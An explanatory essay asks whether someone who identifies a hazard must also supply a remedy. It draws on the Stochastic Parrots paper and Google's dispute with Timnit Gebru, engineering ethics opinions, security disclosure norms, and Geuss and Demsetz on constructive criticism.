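# Whether identifying a hazard obliges the discoverer to supply a mitigation

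## The question, the two positions and the duties they run together

People who point out a danger often hear that they should also say what to do about it. This happens in offices, engineering, medicine and arguments about new technology. The ethical question is whether finding a hazard (something that can cause harm, whether or not it has yet) creates a duty to supply a mitigation (anything that removes the hazard or lessens its harm). Some people think it does. Others hold that the finder need only give a warning, and that the remedy is a job for whoever caused the danger or has the power to end it.

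Both views appeared within a few lines of each other in June 2026 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The site's front page had carried an article about large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce and process language. The article's headline and date, 4 June, come from its entry in a news digest, Latent Space's *The LLM warnings Google fired Timnit Gebru over have all come true* (2026). The warnings were made in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper that the linguist Emily Bender, the Google researcher Timnit Gebru and several colleagues drafted in 2020.

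In the Hacker News thread, one participant went through five warnings that the article credited to the paper, accepting some and doubting others. A second wrote that they could see no suggestion of what to do about any of it. A third asked why the person identifying the problem should provide a solution. A fourth drew an analogy with computer security, where a "red team" attacks an organisation's systems with permission and a "blue team" defends them. They had rarely if ever heard anyone call a good red-team member useless for being unable to fix the holes they found. A fifth asked whether a researcher who discovers that smoking damages the lungs must also provide a way to smoke without damage, and whether failing to do so would make the research less valuable.

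The second participant held their position. They wrote that criticism that stops at "bad things could happen" was not worth paying for, and that since people in the field had always known of these concerns, the open question was largely what to do about them. They found the comparison with smoking unhelpful and asked whether anyone was claiming that AI did acute harms that people were ignoring. When someone asked why it mattered whether a harm was acute or chronic, the answer was that acute harm would mean stopping outright, chronic harm would mean looking for plans to deal with it, and a harm that was both would call for both responses.

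These views are common, though none of these people is an authority and they were writing quickly. The demand for solutions has long been a management slogan, "Don't bring me problems, bring me solutions". Its advocates believe that it reduces whining, makes employees feel more powerful and helps their careers. Sabina Nawaz reports those reasons in *The Problem with Saying “Don’t Bring Me Problems, Bring Me Solutions”*, in the *Harvard Business Review*, but argues for retiring the slogan.

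The demand for a mitigation is more reasonable than the slogan suggests. Attention and money are limited, and a warning can take very little effort to produce. The people who must decide what to do often already know that something might go wrong, so another warning doesn't help them decide. Someone who has to work out a remedy also has to think about what the hazardous activity is for and what people would give up by changing it, which may improve the criticism.

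The opposing view starts from the fact that finding a fault and repairing it can take different skills. Nawaz makes a similar point about business, where not every problem has an easy solution and a significant one may need a group of people with different points of view. An employee who followed the slogan literally would keep quiet about those problems. The truth of a finding also doesn't depend on having a remedy. In the smoking analogy, cigarettes damage lungs whether or not the researcher who noticed has anything to offer smokers.

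### Hazard, mitigation, acute and chronic

*Five steps to risk assessment*, a leaflet from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, includes an open drawer among its examples of hazards. The drawer is a hazard even if nobody has walked into it yet. The leaflet defines "risk" as the chance that a hazard will hurt somebody, together with how bad the injury could be.

*Understanding risk assessment*, a guide from IOSH, a professional body for safety specialists, explains that blocking off a wet floor makes a slip less likely and that cleaning up the spill removes the hazard. Both measures are mitigations in the sense used here, and "remedy" means the same thing. Stopping the hazardous activity altogether also counts. In the exchange above, the commenter who brought up smoking asked about a remedy that would let people go on smoking, but giving up cigarettes is a remedy too. Another participant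 wrote that the question had also been whether large-scale use of LLMs should go ahead before anyone had dealt with the concerns. The participant who wanted solutions asked in return whether that meant stopping all progress. They disagreed partly about whether "stop" or "wait" counts as an answer.

Acute harm follows quickly from a short exposure or a single event, as when someone knocks over a kettle and scalds a hand. Chronic harm builds up over long or repeated exposure and often shows only after a delay, as when a carpenter loses hearing after twenty years beside a loud saw. The terms don't indicate severity, since a scald may heal in a week while the carpenter's hearing loss may be permanent.

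A harm can be acute without being imminent. An overloaded roof may stand for years after an inspector notices the problem, then fall in a few seconds and cause acute injuries.

### Seven duties

There are at least seven things that somebody might have a duty to do between noticing a danger and removing it, so the demand "you should provide a solution" and the reply "why should I?" can each be about several duties at once. The example of a puddle on a supermarket floor shows how these duties differ.

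- To look for hazards: walking the aisles to check for spills.
- To report them: telling the staff about the puddle.
- To back the report with evidence: showing them where it is.
- To mention mitigations already known: pointing out that there is a mop in the cupboard.
- To call for a halt: asking the staff to close the aisle.
- To propose a remedy: working out that a freezer door is dripping and suggesting a new seal.
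- To build or pay for the remedy: fitting the seal, or buying it.

A customer who tells a cashier about a puddle has given a bare warning, a report of a hazard with no proposed mitigation. Few people would think worse of the customer for leaving without mopping the floor, but most would think much worse of a manager who did the same. Both know about the same hazard, which suggests that knowledge alone does not determine what a person is obliged to do about it.

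The duties also require different things of the finder. Looking takes time, and reporting takes little more than someone to tell. Mentioning known mitigations requires some reading. Calling for a halt requires a judgment that the activity is not worth its dangers in the meantime, which a person may be able to make without knowing how to make the activity safe. Designing a remedy takes skill that the finder may lack, and carrying it out may also take money or authority. A person can therefore consistently accept the duties near the top of the list and reject those near the bottom. Moving from "you must tell us" to "you must fix it" requires a further argument, for instance that the finder caused the danger or took a job that includes repairing it.

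Written rules often impose only the earlier duties on the list. Under *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999*, every employee in Britain must tell the employer, or a colleague responsible for safety, about any work situation that someone with the employee's training would reasonably consider a serious and immediate danger. Employees must also report shortcomings in the employer's protective arrangements, but the provision does not require them to repair anything. The duty to report covers matters that affect the employee's own safety or arise from the employee's own work, and it lapses if somebody has already reported the matter.

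The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018) makes a similar distinction in its code of ethics. Every computing professional has an obligation to report signs of risk in a system, but only after carefully assessing the situation, because "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful". When well-meant work does unintended harm, the obligation to undo or mitigate it falls on "those responsible". The distinction is less clear elsewhere in the code. ACM calls for extraordinary care to "identify and mitigate potential risks in machine learning systems", without specifying whether one person has to do both. It also asks members to give "constructive" reviews of one another's work, which on some readings includes suggesting improvements.

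Engineers have worked through the later duties case by case. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States publishes opinions on short factual scenarios. One of these, *Public Welfare*, concerns a house with a failing roof. The owner hired an engineer to inspect it. Changes to the shingles had added weight that the frame could not carry, and the engineer advised repairs immediately, or at least before the next snowstorm. He offered to design the repair for a reasonable fee. The owner declined and had a lawyer tell the engineer to stay out of the matter. Weeks later, nobody had worked on the roof.

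The board concluded that the engineer still had to act, for example by explaining the danger to the owner's lawyer and suggesting that an independent consultant give a second opinion. He did not have to go to the authorities at once, because the board saw no imminent threat. The opinion did not oblige him to design the repair unpaid, only to press the warning and help others check it.

The board compared him with an engineer who had designed a large commercial building and found an omission in his own calculations after the occupants moved in. Severe but not unusual winds could have brought the building down. The designer promptly reported the error and supplied a corrective design. The board had called both steps ethical and commendable, though it condemned a plan to keep the danger secret during the repairs. The board thought the two men's obligations might differ, partly because the designer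 had created the danger, while the other man had only inspected someone else's roof.

In a third scenario, an engineer designed and built a barn, then sold it. The buyer later extended it, removing parts of the columns and footings that held up the roof. The engineer feared it would collapse under heavy snow and told the town supervisor, who promised to look into it but did nothing. NSPE treated this as a classic case of how far an engineer's obligation extends after pointing out a danger. The board advised putting the warning in writing to both the supervisor and the new owner, watching what happened, and going to county or state officials if the town still did not act. So even the duty to report can range from speaking to one official to writing letters for months.

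For comparison, the board cited a bridge with rotten piles. In June 2000 an inspector phoned a local government engineer to say that the bridge needed to close, without proposing a repair, and the engineer had barricades up within the hour. Over the following days, a consulting firm determined that seven piles needed replacing.

These opinions bind one profession, whose members promise to put public safety first, so they cannot establish what a critic of language models owes anyone. They are still an example of people taking the duty to warn very seriously while treating the design of a remedy as a separate matter.

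The duty to mention known mitigations is easy to overlook because it looks like a smaller version of the duty to propose a new one, but it only requires knowing the existing research. Google's complaint about the Stochastic Parrots paper in 2020 was partly about this duty. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google AI, told colleagues that the paper ignored recent work on making language models more energy-efficient and on reducing their bias, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). This complaint did not require Bender and Gebru to come up with a solution of their own. The draft the magazine obtained did refer to several such efforts and argued that they had not gone far enough.

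### Asking for evidence and asking for a remedy

One reply in the June 2026 thread used the red-team analogy to criticize the Stochastic Parrots paper. The commenter agreed that red teams need not repair what they break. But red teams produce proofs of concept, working demonstrations that an attack succeeds, and the commenter wrote that the paper did not have one.

That is a demand for evidence. A convincing demonstration would fully meet it without a fix, but even a very good fix for a danger that nobody had shown to exist would not meet it at all. The participant who had asked what to do about the warnings would have accepted the fix and found the demonstration insufficient.

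Security practice separates the two requests. CERT/CC is a centre that helps people who find software flaws deal with the makers. According to its guide, *Reporter Vulnerability Response Process*, a good report typically includes the affected version, how the finder came across the flaw, its likely impact, and code or instructions that demonstrate it. A suggested patch is only "ideally" included. The centre's model rules, *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters*, require a little less demonstration than the commenter did. Reporters should give enough detail for others to reproduce the fault, but an actual exploit is optional. They should not send in raw output from automated testing tools without explaining why it reveals a security problem, and they must not flood an organisation with poor reports. The rules set strict standards for the quality of a warning but do not require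 the reporter to supply a fix.

Red teams may owe slightly more. Their task, as the American standards agency NIST defines it in *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, includes demonstrating both the impact of successful attacks and "what works for the defenders". Showing what works contributes to a remedy, although defending is still the blue team's job.

A proof of concept works well for a flaw that someone can trigger right away on a test machine. It is harder to know what would serve as equivalent evidence for a harm that is spread thinly over many people or takes years to appear. The Stochastic Parrots draft relied largely on other researchers' published work, with 128 references by MIT Technology Review's count. A reader may find this evidence weaker than a demonstration, or may think it is the only kind available for some of the paper's claims. Either way, the disagreement is about whether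 the hazard is real and how large it is, and proposing a remedy would not resolve it.

People easily confuse the two complaints, partly because both leave a listener feeling that there is nothing to act on. "Too vague" can mean that the critic has not shown what goes wrong, or that the critic has not said what to do. A working fix can also serve as evidence, because if a patch stops the fault, the fault was probably where the reporter said it was. The same person will often make both complaints together. The participant who wanted solutions also wrote that they would change the make-up of any security team that merely announced that the other teams "could be flawed". Such a team has found no specific flaw, and it could answer that complaint by finding one, without having to repair it. The same participant's remark that nobody had been blindsided by the paper's concerns is a different complaint,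 that the warning is old news, and an old warning can be well supported and still lack a remedy.

One commenter tried to answer the original complaint by saying, from memory, that the paper had proposed data sheets for training data, like those that come with hardware components. The participant who had asked for solutions replied that a different concern, about the diversity of the teams building these systems, had irked them more. A paper that names several hazards may offer a remedy for one and only warn about another, so anyone asking whether it supplies a solution has to ask about each hazard separately.

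## The Stochastic Parrots paper and the demand that critics offer solutions

The Stochastic Parrots paper began in September 2020, when Timnit Gebru asked Emily Bender whether she had written anything about the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, and they decided to write something together. Simonite (2021) recounts in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Margaret Mitchell, who ran Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru, joined the project along with three other Google researchers. Bender brought in a graduate student, Angelina McMillan-Major. The paper came out in March 2021 with four names instead of seven because Google would not let its employees sign, and Mitchell appeared as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

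### What the paper warned of

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether language models could be too big. In 2019, Google's BERT had 340 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). In 2021, Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion. Bender and her colleagues doubted that researchers had thought enough about the risks of this growth.

"Stochastic Parrots" first discusses energy use. It cites an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that one training procedure, which included an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. The paper also asks whether the people who would suffer from the emissions were benefiting from the models. Rising seas threaten the Maldives, but nobody was building comparable models in Dhivehi, the language spoken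 there.

"Stochastic Parrots" warned that nobody knew what was in the training data. OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, much of it collected automatically from the web. Even a collection that large can leave people out. The data for an earlier model, GPT-2, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men. The makers of another dataset dropped every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, which probably also removed writing by gay and transgender people for one another. The paper used the term "documentation debt" for the situation of a team whose dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards.

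A model picks up the prejudices in such text. Earlier researchers had found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and that models like GPT-3 could produce abusive text from harmless prompts. "Stochastic Parrots" predicted that readers would absorb some of these stereotypes and that developers would collect the output as training data for the next model.

The title comes from the paper's best-known claim, that a language model strings together pieces of language according to how they combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning, because they are used to text written by people. The authors thought this would do harm when the text was wrong or malicious and nobody was accountable for it. In their example from machine translation, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated "good morning"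 in his Facebook post as "attack them". They also warned that if models could score well on language tests by exploiting accidental cues, researchers chasing higher scores might learn little about how to build a machine that understands language.

### The mitigations it proposed

The Stochastic Parrots paper devotes a section to suggestions and makes more in earlier sections. They include calls for researchers to show restraint, proposals for further research, and fixes that a team could have used in 2021.

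| Warning | Halts and limits | Research directions | Fixes usable in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and money | Weigh the costs before choosing a project | More efficient models; methods that need less data | Measure and report energy use; run experiments where electricity is cleaner |
| Data too large to document | Collect only as much as the budget can document | None specific | Budget for documentation from the start; use an existing framework for it |
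| Absorbed bias | None specific | Further training on selected text as social views change | Choose texts deliberately instead of scraping everything and filtering afterwards |
| Fluent text mistaken for understanding | Understand the effects before building systems that mimic people | Watermarks for synthetic text; regulation; study of how models get their scores | None |

Several of the people who identified this hazard had already built part of a remedy. The documentation frameworks included datasheets, which record why and how someone assembled a dataset, so the June 2026 commenter who remembered data sheets was right. Gebru had led the work on datasheets, and Bender had helped to develop a similar scheme for language data. In 2019, Mitchell, Gebru and seven others had introduced "model cards", which set out the conditions in which an algorithm works well or badly. Google's cloud division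 had adopted them, according to Simonite.

Two other proposals apply to all four warnings. In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes. In value sensitive design, a team identifies everyone a technology will affect, including people who never use it, and tries to design for what they value. Any research group could have done either in 2021, but both are mostly ways of finding hazards. A team that foresaw in a pre-mortem that its chatbot would invent legal cases would still have needed a way to prevent it. In later slides about the paper, Bender similarly called documenting bias an important first step "but not a solution" (Bender (2022), in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*).

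The limit on data collection would have had large effects, though it sounds minor. People cannot thoroughly document hundreds of gigabytes of web text on an ordinary research budget, so a laboratory that followed the rule probably could not have trained GPT-3. Bender and colleagues openly advocated backing off from ever larger models, but they did not call for a ban. They also asked how researchers could lessen the risks if the field decided it needed large models after all. Readers will find much less of a solution in the paper if they don't count building something smaller as one.

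"Stochastic Parrots" offers its weakest remedies for the hazard in its title, which is that people mistake fluent text for understanding. The paper raises watermarking and regulation only as questions, in a passage about how to keep large models for speech recognition while limiting the harm they do elsewhere. It offers nothing that a company could have installed to prevent the mistake.

### Google's objection

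In November 2020 a Google executive told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Her manager could read her the reviewers' criticisms but not give her a copy. According to Gebru's account and her notes from the time, which Simonite reports, the reviewers thought the paper was too bleak and said Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls the paper described.

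Jeff Dean explained more fully in an email to staff, which appears in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He complained that the paper left out research on efficiency and bias, and that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice when the company required two weeks.

Asking critics to report known mitigations demands less of them than asking for new ones, and is easier to justify. Known mitigations affect how big a hazard is, so a critic who omits them may describe the hazard inaccurately. A reader who sees the figure of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and nothing about more efficient methods, will probably overestimate the emissions from training a typical model.

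That figure turned out to be far too high. In April 2021 David Patterson, Jeff Dean and colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. They put the emissions from the design search behind that figure at about 1/88 of what Strubell's team had calculated. Google had run the search and had the records. Bender and her co-authors could not have cited the correction, which came out after their paper.

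Whether they ignored the research that did exist is less clear. The published version covers several techniques for shrinking models, a workshop on efficient language processing, proposals to judge research on its efficiency, and tools for tracking energy use. The authors finished this version in January 2021, after the dispute, so it may be more thorough than the draft Google reviewed, though that draft also mentioned such efforts. Either way, complaints about citations usually lead to revisions. Gebru had written six pages in response to the criticisms, asking how she might revise the paper. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

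Dean also seems to have made a broader demand. In a 2021 Hacker News thread, a commenter quoted a document Dean had published, in which he wrote that highlighting risks without pointing out methods to understand and mitigate them "misses the mark on helping with these problems". "Pointing out" could still mean pointing to existing methods. Some people in the thread read it as a demand for solutions, and one asked how a researcher who had identified a problem would also know how to mitigate it. Another defended Dean, writing that people had known about these problems for years and that a paper with no new problems and no solutions should not be a paper.

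That is a reasonable standard for an experimental result, but it would rule out most surveys. A survey can be useful by bringing findings about energy, data and bias to people who had read only one of those literatures. The paper also made proposals, as the table shows.

A better case for Google's demand would start from Gebru and Mitchell's jobs. A company that pays people to lead a team on ethical AI can reasonably expect more from them than from a linguist at a university. The team had sometimes helped fix products. After its members noticed that Gmail's suggested replies treated engineers as men, a conversation with one of the product's engineers helped get the feature changed. Mitchell sometimes wrote safeguards for product teams herself, because Google did not regularly assign engineers to such work. But the team's main job was research, and the argument would not apply to Bender or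 McMillan-Major, who did not work for Google.

Google says Gebru resigned, because she had written that she would leave unless the company met several conditions, including naming everyone Dean had consulted about the paper. Gebru says Google fired her, because she had asked to agree on a leaving date after her holiday, as MIT Technology Review reported, and the company ended her employment before she got back.

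### Goldberg and Lissack

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg published a short critique in January 2021, *A criticism of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"*. He thought "Stochastic Parrots" was wrong to focus on size, since language models of any size could cause most of the harms it described. He also thought it presented a political position as if it were settled, by assuming that a good model reflects language as it ought to be, when someone could reasonably want a model that reflects the language people actually use.

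If Goldberg was right about size, some of the proposed remedies would not work. Building smaller models, for example, would do little about fluent text that nobody is accountable for, because smaller models can produce it too. The objection has less force against the paper's warnings about energy and documentation, because those problems do get worse with size. The same is true of its warning that users can extract personal information from a model's training data, since research it cited had found larger models more vulnerable to this.

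Michael Lissack was harsher. In *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), he faulted the authors for presenting advocacy as research, leaving their assumptions unstated, and listing harms "as if benefits did not matter". The last complaint matters for remedies because people cannot judge a proposal to stop or slow down without knowing what they would lose.

The authors have at least partial replies to Lissack's criticism. "Stochastic Parrots" discusses one benefit in detail, automatic captions for deaf and hard of hearing people. The authors argued that larger models might not be the only way to get better captions, and noted that the largest models were too slow for live speech anyway. Bender also accepts that the paper was advocacy of a kind. In her 2022 slides she described it as a "survey/position paper" without new data or experiments. Lissack still had a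 point, since one example is not a comparison of costs and benefits. The authors' main argument about benefits was that most language technology served people who were already well off.

Bender and Mitchell both returned to the paper in 2026, Bender in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, on Medium, and Mitchell in *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*. By then people were using the phrase for AI in general. In *🎯🦜* (2026), the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio reread the original passage line by line and pointed out that its claims concern the text a language model generates and what that text is based on, not a whole product, which may include a search engine, a timetable and other software.

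### Who does the repairs

In *ChatGPT, Galactica, and the Progress Trap* (WIRED, December 2022), Abeba Birhane and Deborah Raji objected to the demand for solutions on different grounds. A few weeks earlier, Meta had released Galactica, a language model for scientific text, and withdrawn the public demonstration within days because it produced convincing nonsense. They wrote that developers take credit for what a model does well and blame its failures on society, the data or the users. They argued that the work of repair then falls on the people the model harms.

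On this view, it is unfair to ask "what would you do about it?", even politely. The company chose to release the product and earns money from it. A person insulted by the product has already done some unpaid testing by noticing the problem, and is now being asked to do unpaid engineering too. If they decline, the company can treat the complaint as incomplete.

The argument is strongest for people who never chose to be involved with the technology. It applies less well to Gebru and Mitchell, whom Google paid to study these problems, and it doesn't justify a company in refusing a remedy that a critic offers. Someone can also want a say in the remedy without wanting to build it. In Time's *Timnit Gebru on Not Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI* (2022), Gebru argued that people harmed by technology should get to imagine a future of their own choosing.

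### A critique that ends in a discussion

The linguist Philip Resnik went further than Bender and her co-authors on bias. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (*Computational Linguistics*, 2025), he argued that harmful bias is an inevitable result of how these models currently work. A model learns from patterns in which words occur together. Some of those patterns come from what words mean, some from facts about the world and some from prejudice, and the design gives the model no principled way to tell them apart. Resnik concluded that dealing properly with the problem requires reconsidering the models' underlying assumptions. He offered no replacement design and said his main goal was to provoke thoughtful discussion.

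The participant in the June 2026 thread who wanted solutions would presumably not have paid for Resnik's work. But if he is right, his conclusion is useful without a fix. A company can learn from it that filters and further training will reduce harmful bias without eliminating it, so the company should not promise to eliminate it or use the models where only an unbiased system would do. Asking Resnik how to remove the bias from current models would be asking for something he has argued cannot exist. The remaining options are to reduce the bias, design something else, or not use the models for some purposes.

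The conclusion is less helpful to someone who has to choose between imperfect options. An employer deciding whether a model should sort job applications wants to know if it is more biased than the person who sorts them now, and knowing that some bias will always remain doesn't help with that comparison. A discussion can also go on for years while nothing changes. Critics sometimes reply that they want to shift the burden of proof onto the people who want to go ahead, an idea the philosopher Raymond Geuss has defended.

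The Stochastic Parrots paper started a discussion, though Google's reaction had a lot to do with that. Mitchell had expected the paper to seem boring, and Bender said in slides from 2022 that most of her audience had probably heard of it in the news before reading it. Google researchers later cited it in a paper on the same topic, according to Bloomberg's *Google Paper Cites Research at Center of Its Staff Firestorm*. But in the same slides, Bender answered "No" when she asked whether the development of large language models had slowed down, and "Yes, but…" when she asked whether documentation had become more common.

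### The warnings in late 2026

Several of the paper's warnings have held up well, but not all of them have come true, contrary to the headline that reached Hacker News in June 2026.

The energy warning has held up in general, though its most striking number has not. Engineers have made models much more efficient, as Dean said they would, but companies have used the savings to build and run far more of them. "Stochastic Parrots" also pointed out that running a model after release might eventually use more energy than training it, which is a bigger concern now that chatbots are everyday products. Gebru was still making the environmental case in a November 2026 podcast, where she described the toll of data centres and said they aren't really necessary (Duran, 2026, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*). Someone who finds the models valuable could agree with her about the harm data centres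 do but not about whether people need them.

The warning about data has held up better than any other. Datasets have kept growing, and the leading companies mostly do not disclose what is in them. The warning about bias has held up in part. Companies now train models on human feedback, which has made openly abusive output much less common, but subtler stereotypes remain. The related warning about outdated views has held up less well. "Stochastic Parrots" argued that even large corporations probably could not afford to retrain models often enough to keep up with changes in language. Companies now release new models every few months and connect them to current sources, though that doesn't guarantee that the models represent changing views fairly.

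People still mistake fluent text for the words of someone who knows what they are talking about, as "Stochastic Parrots" warned they would. The paper's doubts about the research itself have held up badly. It asked whether pursuing larger models and higher scores was leading the field away from real language understanding. Philosophers can still dispute whether today's models understand anything, but the models now write working software and solve research problems in mathematics, and the alternatives the paper favored have produced nothing comparable. One commenter in the June 2026 Hacker News thread made a similar point, doubting that many of the experts on language understanding had been doing any better than the models do today.

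Bender has since made a stronger claim than the paper did. She told a college audience that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance" (The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*). If she means that correct answers are lucky accidents, this is wrong, because the models are right far too often on hard problems. Salvaggio defends a narrower idea, that the systems produce fluent text "with no informed intention" and without accountability. Better performance does not refute the point about accountability. Even he questions the claim that the text rests on no model of the reader's state of mind, since developers use human feedback to adjust the text to an imagined reader.

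The authors have kept proposing remedies, some firmer than those in the paper. Mitchell (2024) told a United States Senate committee that developers need to do due diligence before they build a system, such as using earlier research to predict what it will be like. In a January 2026 interview with Gulan, Bender called for privacy rights, environmental protections, support for workers who organise, and ways to verify authentic media. By August, Bender (2026) was urging people to leave the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance to AI, which is also a mitigation for someone who thinks the technology should not be in use.

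It is hard to know whether better remedies in 2021 would have changed much, but the four warnings give some evidence. The warning about documentation came with the most complete remedy, with frameworks ready to use and a clear rule about how much data to collect. Companies adopted the easier part, publishing cards that describe their models, and ignored the rule, which would have limited what they could build. On bias, "Stochastic Parrots" only speculated that further training on carefully chosen text might help. Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison of OpenAI tested that idea in 2021, and Bender later listed their work as a partial proof of concept. Companies later used this general kind of training on a very large scale, partly because it also made the models more useful to customers.

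So the remedy that spread was one that suited the companies. This partly supports the people who ask critics for solutions, because a critic may achieve more by finding a remedy that developers also want than by asking them to build less. But Bender and her co-authors were badly placed to develop that remedy for the largest models. OpenAI had not released GPT-3 or its training data, so outsiders could not inspect the data or retrain the model as they chose.

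## Whether a critic must know a better way

Bender and her co-authors offered remedies, though some were weak. Many critics have none, and people often treat this as a fault in the criticism itself. The philosopher Raymond Geuss (2012) examined this attitude in *Must Criticism Be Constructive?*, a lecture at the University of Kansas. He thought the unease about purely negative criticism was mostly moral. People suspect that a critic who attacks something without suggesting a replacement is shirking a responsibility.

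### The surgeon

In Geuss's example, an unqualified surgeon kills the critic's aunt during a supposedly routine operation. The critic might be able to say up to three things about it:

- What is wrong: the aunt is dead, and she ought not to be.
- What a better outcome would have involved: in medical terms, what would have had to be true for her to survive.
- What to do: the steps the surgeon should have taken.

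Geuss holds that full criticism always includes saying what is wrong and giving reasons. Criticism is constructive in a weak sense when the critic can also describe the alternative, and in a strong sense when the critic can tell the responsible person how to bring it about. He thinks people can often say what is wrong without being able to do either. A nephew who knows no anatomy can still criticise the surgeon without being able to perform the operation himself.

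Geuss calls this an assumption and relies on the example to make it convincing. It is convincing because the standard for judging the operation is that patients should survive routine surgery, which is much simpler than the knowledge a surgeon needs to meet it. Similarly, a passenger can tell that a train is late without knowing how to run a railway.

The word "routine" matters, though, because blaming the surgeon assumes that a better result was possible. If the aunt had needed an operation that no surgeon could perform safely, her death would not be a reason to blame this one. The nephew therefore needs some reason to believe that a better result was possible, such as the survival rate under other surgeons, but he doesn't need to know how they achieve it. He needs even less to establish that the operation killed her, since that would be true even if nobody could have done better.

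Whether the complaint is constructive also depends on who hears it. The nephew can't advise the surgeon on how to operate, but without learning any medicine he can advise the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in Britain, to stop letting unqualified people operate. A critic who can't advise the person who did the harm may still have useful advice for whoever allowed it.

### The oil company's directors

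Geuss's other main example is a critic who tells the directors of British Petroleum (BP) that their policies waste scarce resources and pollute too much. The critic can describe better policies in general terms, such as being less wasteful and encouraging customers to consume in moderation. The directors might answer that a company with such policies would go bankrupt, and that Shell and others would take its place and carry on as before. They could resign, but others would take their seats. If the critic's real view is that companies like BP should not exist, the directors are unlikely to find this constructive.

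Geuss concludes that whether criticism is constructive depends on what a particular person can realistically do. If the critic has to accept the oil company directors' account of what is realistic, the directors can reject any criticism they say they can't act on. The demand for constructive criticism can then shift the burden of proof from the directors, who had to justify their policy, to the critic. The critic now has to design an oil company that is both harmless and profitable, and must drop the complaint if that proves impossible.

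The directors' reply may still be true. If Shell would sell the same oil, restraint by BP alone would achieve little, and the critic ought to know that. The policy would be no less harmful, but the critic would have a reason to take the complaint to a government, which can make rules for both companies.

Geuss also explains why alternatives are harder to describe than they seem. A constructive critic claims that one thing can replace another and do better. This claim is easy to make when an adult tells a child to pick up sugar with tongs instead of fingers. It is harder to make for chopsticks, which can replace a fork only for people who have learned to use them, and can't replace a spoon for soup. Motor vehicles could replace horses only once people had learned to drive. The bigger the proposed change, the more of its surroundings the critic has to consider, and the harder it is for people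 to agree that the result would be better overall.

The demand for a complete alternative is easiest to meet for small complaints and hardest for large ones. Geuss worries that this demand can rule out radical criticism, since nobody understands the whole world well enough to redesign it. The same difficulty is a reason for caution about radical change. Geuss accepts this in part, noting that people would still need some way of getting food after a revolution.

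Geuss concedes at the end that asking for constructive criticism can be a laudable way of reminding people that somebody has to decide what to do. He thinks critics can abdicate their responsibility by being mindlessly destructive, but also by accepting the demand to be constructive. In his view, nobody can settle in advance which attitude is appropriate, and he doesn't offer a method for settling it in a particular case.

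### Demsetz and the second singer

Economists have a more demanding argument for requiring alternatives, which began as a dispute about who should pay for research. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow argued that private companies would invest too little in research. Sharing a discovery costs very little, so society benefits most if everyone can use it for free. But an inventor who gives a discovery away earns nothing from it, and one who charges for it prevents some people from using it. Research is also risky, and inventors can't fully insure themselves against failure, because the insurance would weaken their incentive to succeed. Arrow concluded that the best allocation of resources would require research funding from the government or another nonprofit body.

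According to the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), Harold Demsetz objected in *Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint* (1969) that nobody can tell whether the government would do better if they examine only the market. He gave the name "nirvana approach" to comparing a real arrangement with an ideal one and concluding from the gap that the real one is inefficient. In *Alligators in Nirvana*, a speech she gave as a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Hester Peirce illustrated the mistake with a story from the economist George Stigler. A judge at an opera competition hears the first of two singers make mistakes and gives the prize to the second without listening to her.

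Demsetz described three errors people make when they criticize an existing arrangement. They assume that an alternative they haven't examined will work, they ignore what an improvement would cost, or they rely on people being different from how they are. To illustrate the second error, he noted that mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because it would cost too much to dig up, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. On the third, he pointed out that government employees may dislike risk as much as anyone else does.

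Criticism that comes without an alternative faces a serious objection. Every real arrangement has faults, so a list of faults can't distinguish a bad arrangement from the best one available. Suppose a critic correctly shows that a surgeon loses 2% of his patients, and the hospital dismisses him. If the only available replacement loses 4%, more patients will die. People also see faults more easily in something they use every day than in something nobody has tried, so a hospital that acted on every well-founded complaint would probably make many changes for the worse.

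The economist Oliver Williamson proposed a stricter rule in his 2009 Nobel lecture. He would presume that an existing way of organising something is efficient unless somebody can describe a feasible alternative and implement it with an expected net gain, after counting the costs of the change. A critic with no alternative therefore loses, unless they can rebut the presumption by showing that the obstacles to a better arrangement are unfair. For example, if the oil companies had used predatory tactics to keep out a cleaner competitor, their directors could not use the lack of one as a defence.

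Demsetz was right that "this is harmful" does not imply "this should be replaced". But his argument doesn't refute the finding of harm, and he didn't think it did. According to Peirce, Demsetz was willing to concede that a market economy fails to allocate resources ideally. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reprints a passage in which he also allowed economists to use an ideal as a standard for measuring how far each real option falls short. The hospital cannot compare its two surgeons until somebody finds out that the first one loses 2% of his patients, and finding that out is half of the work Demsetz asked for.

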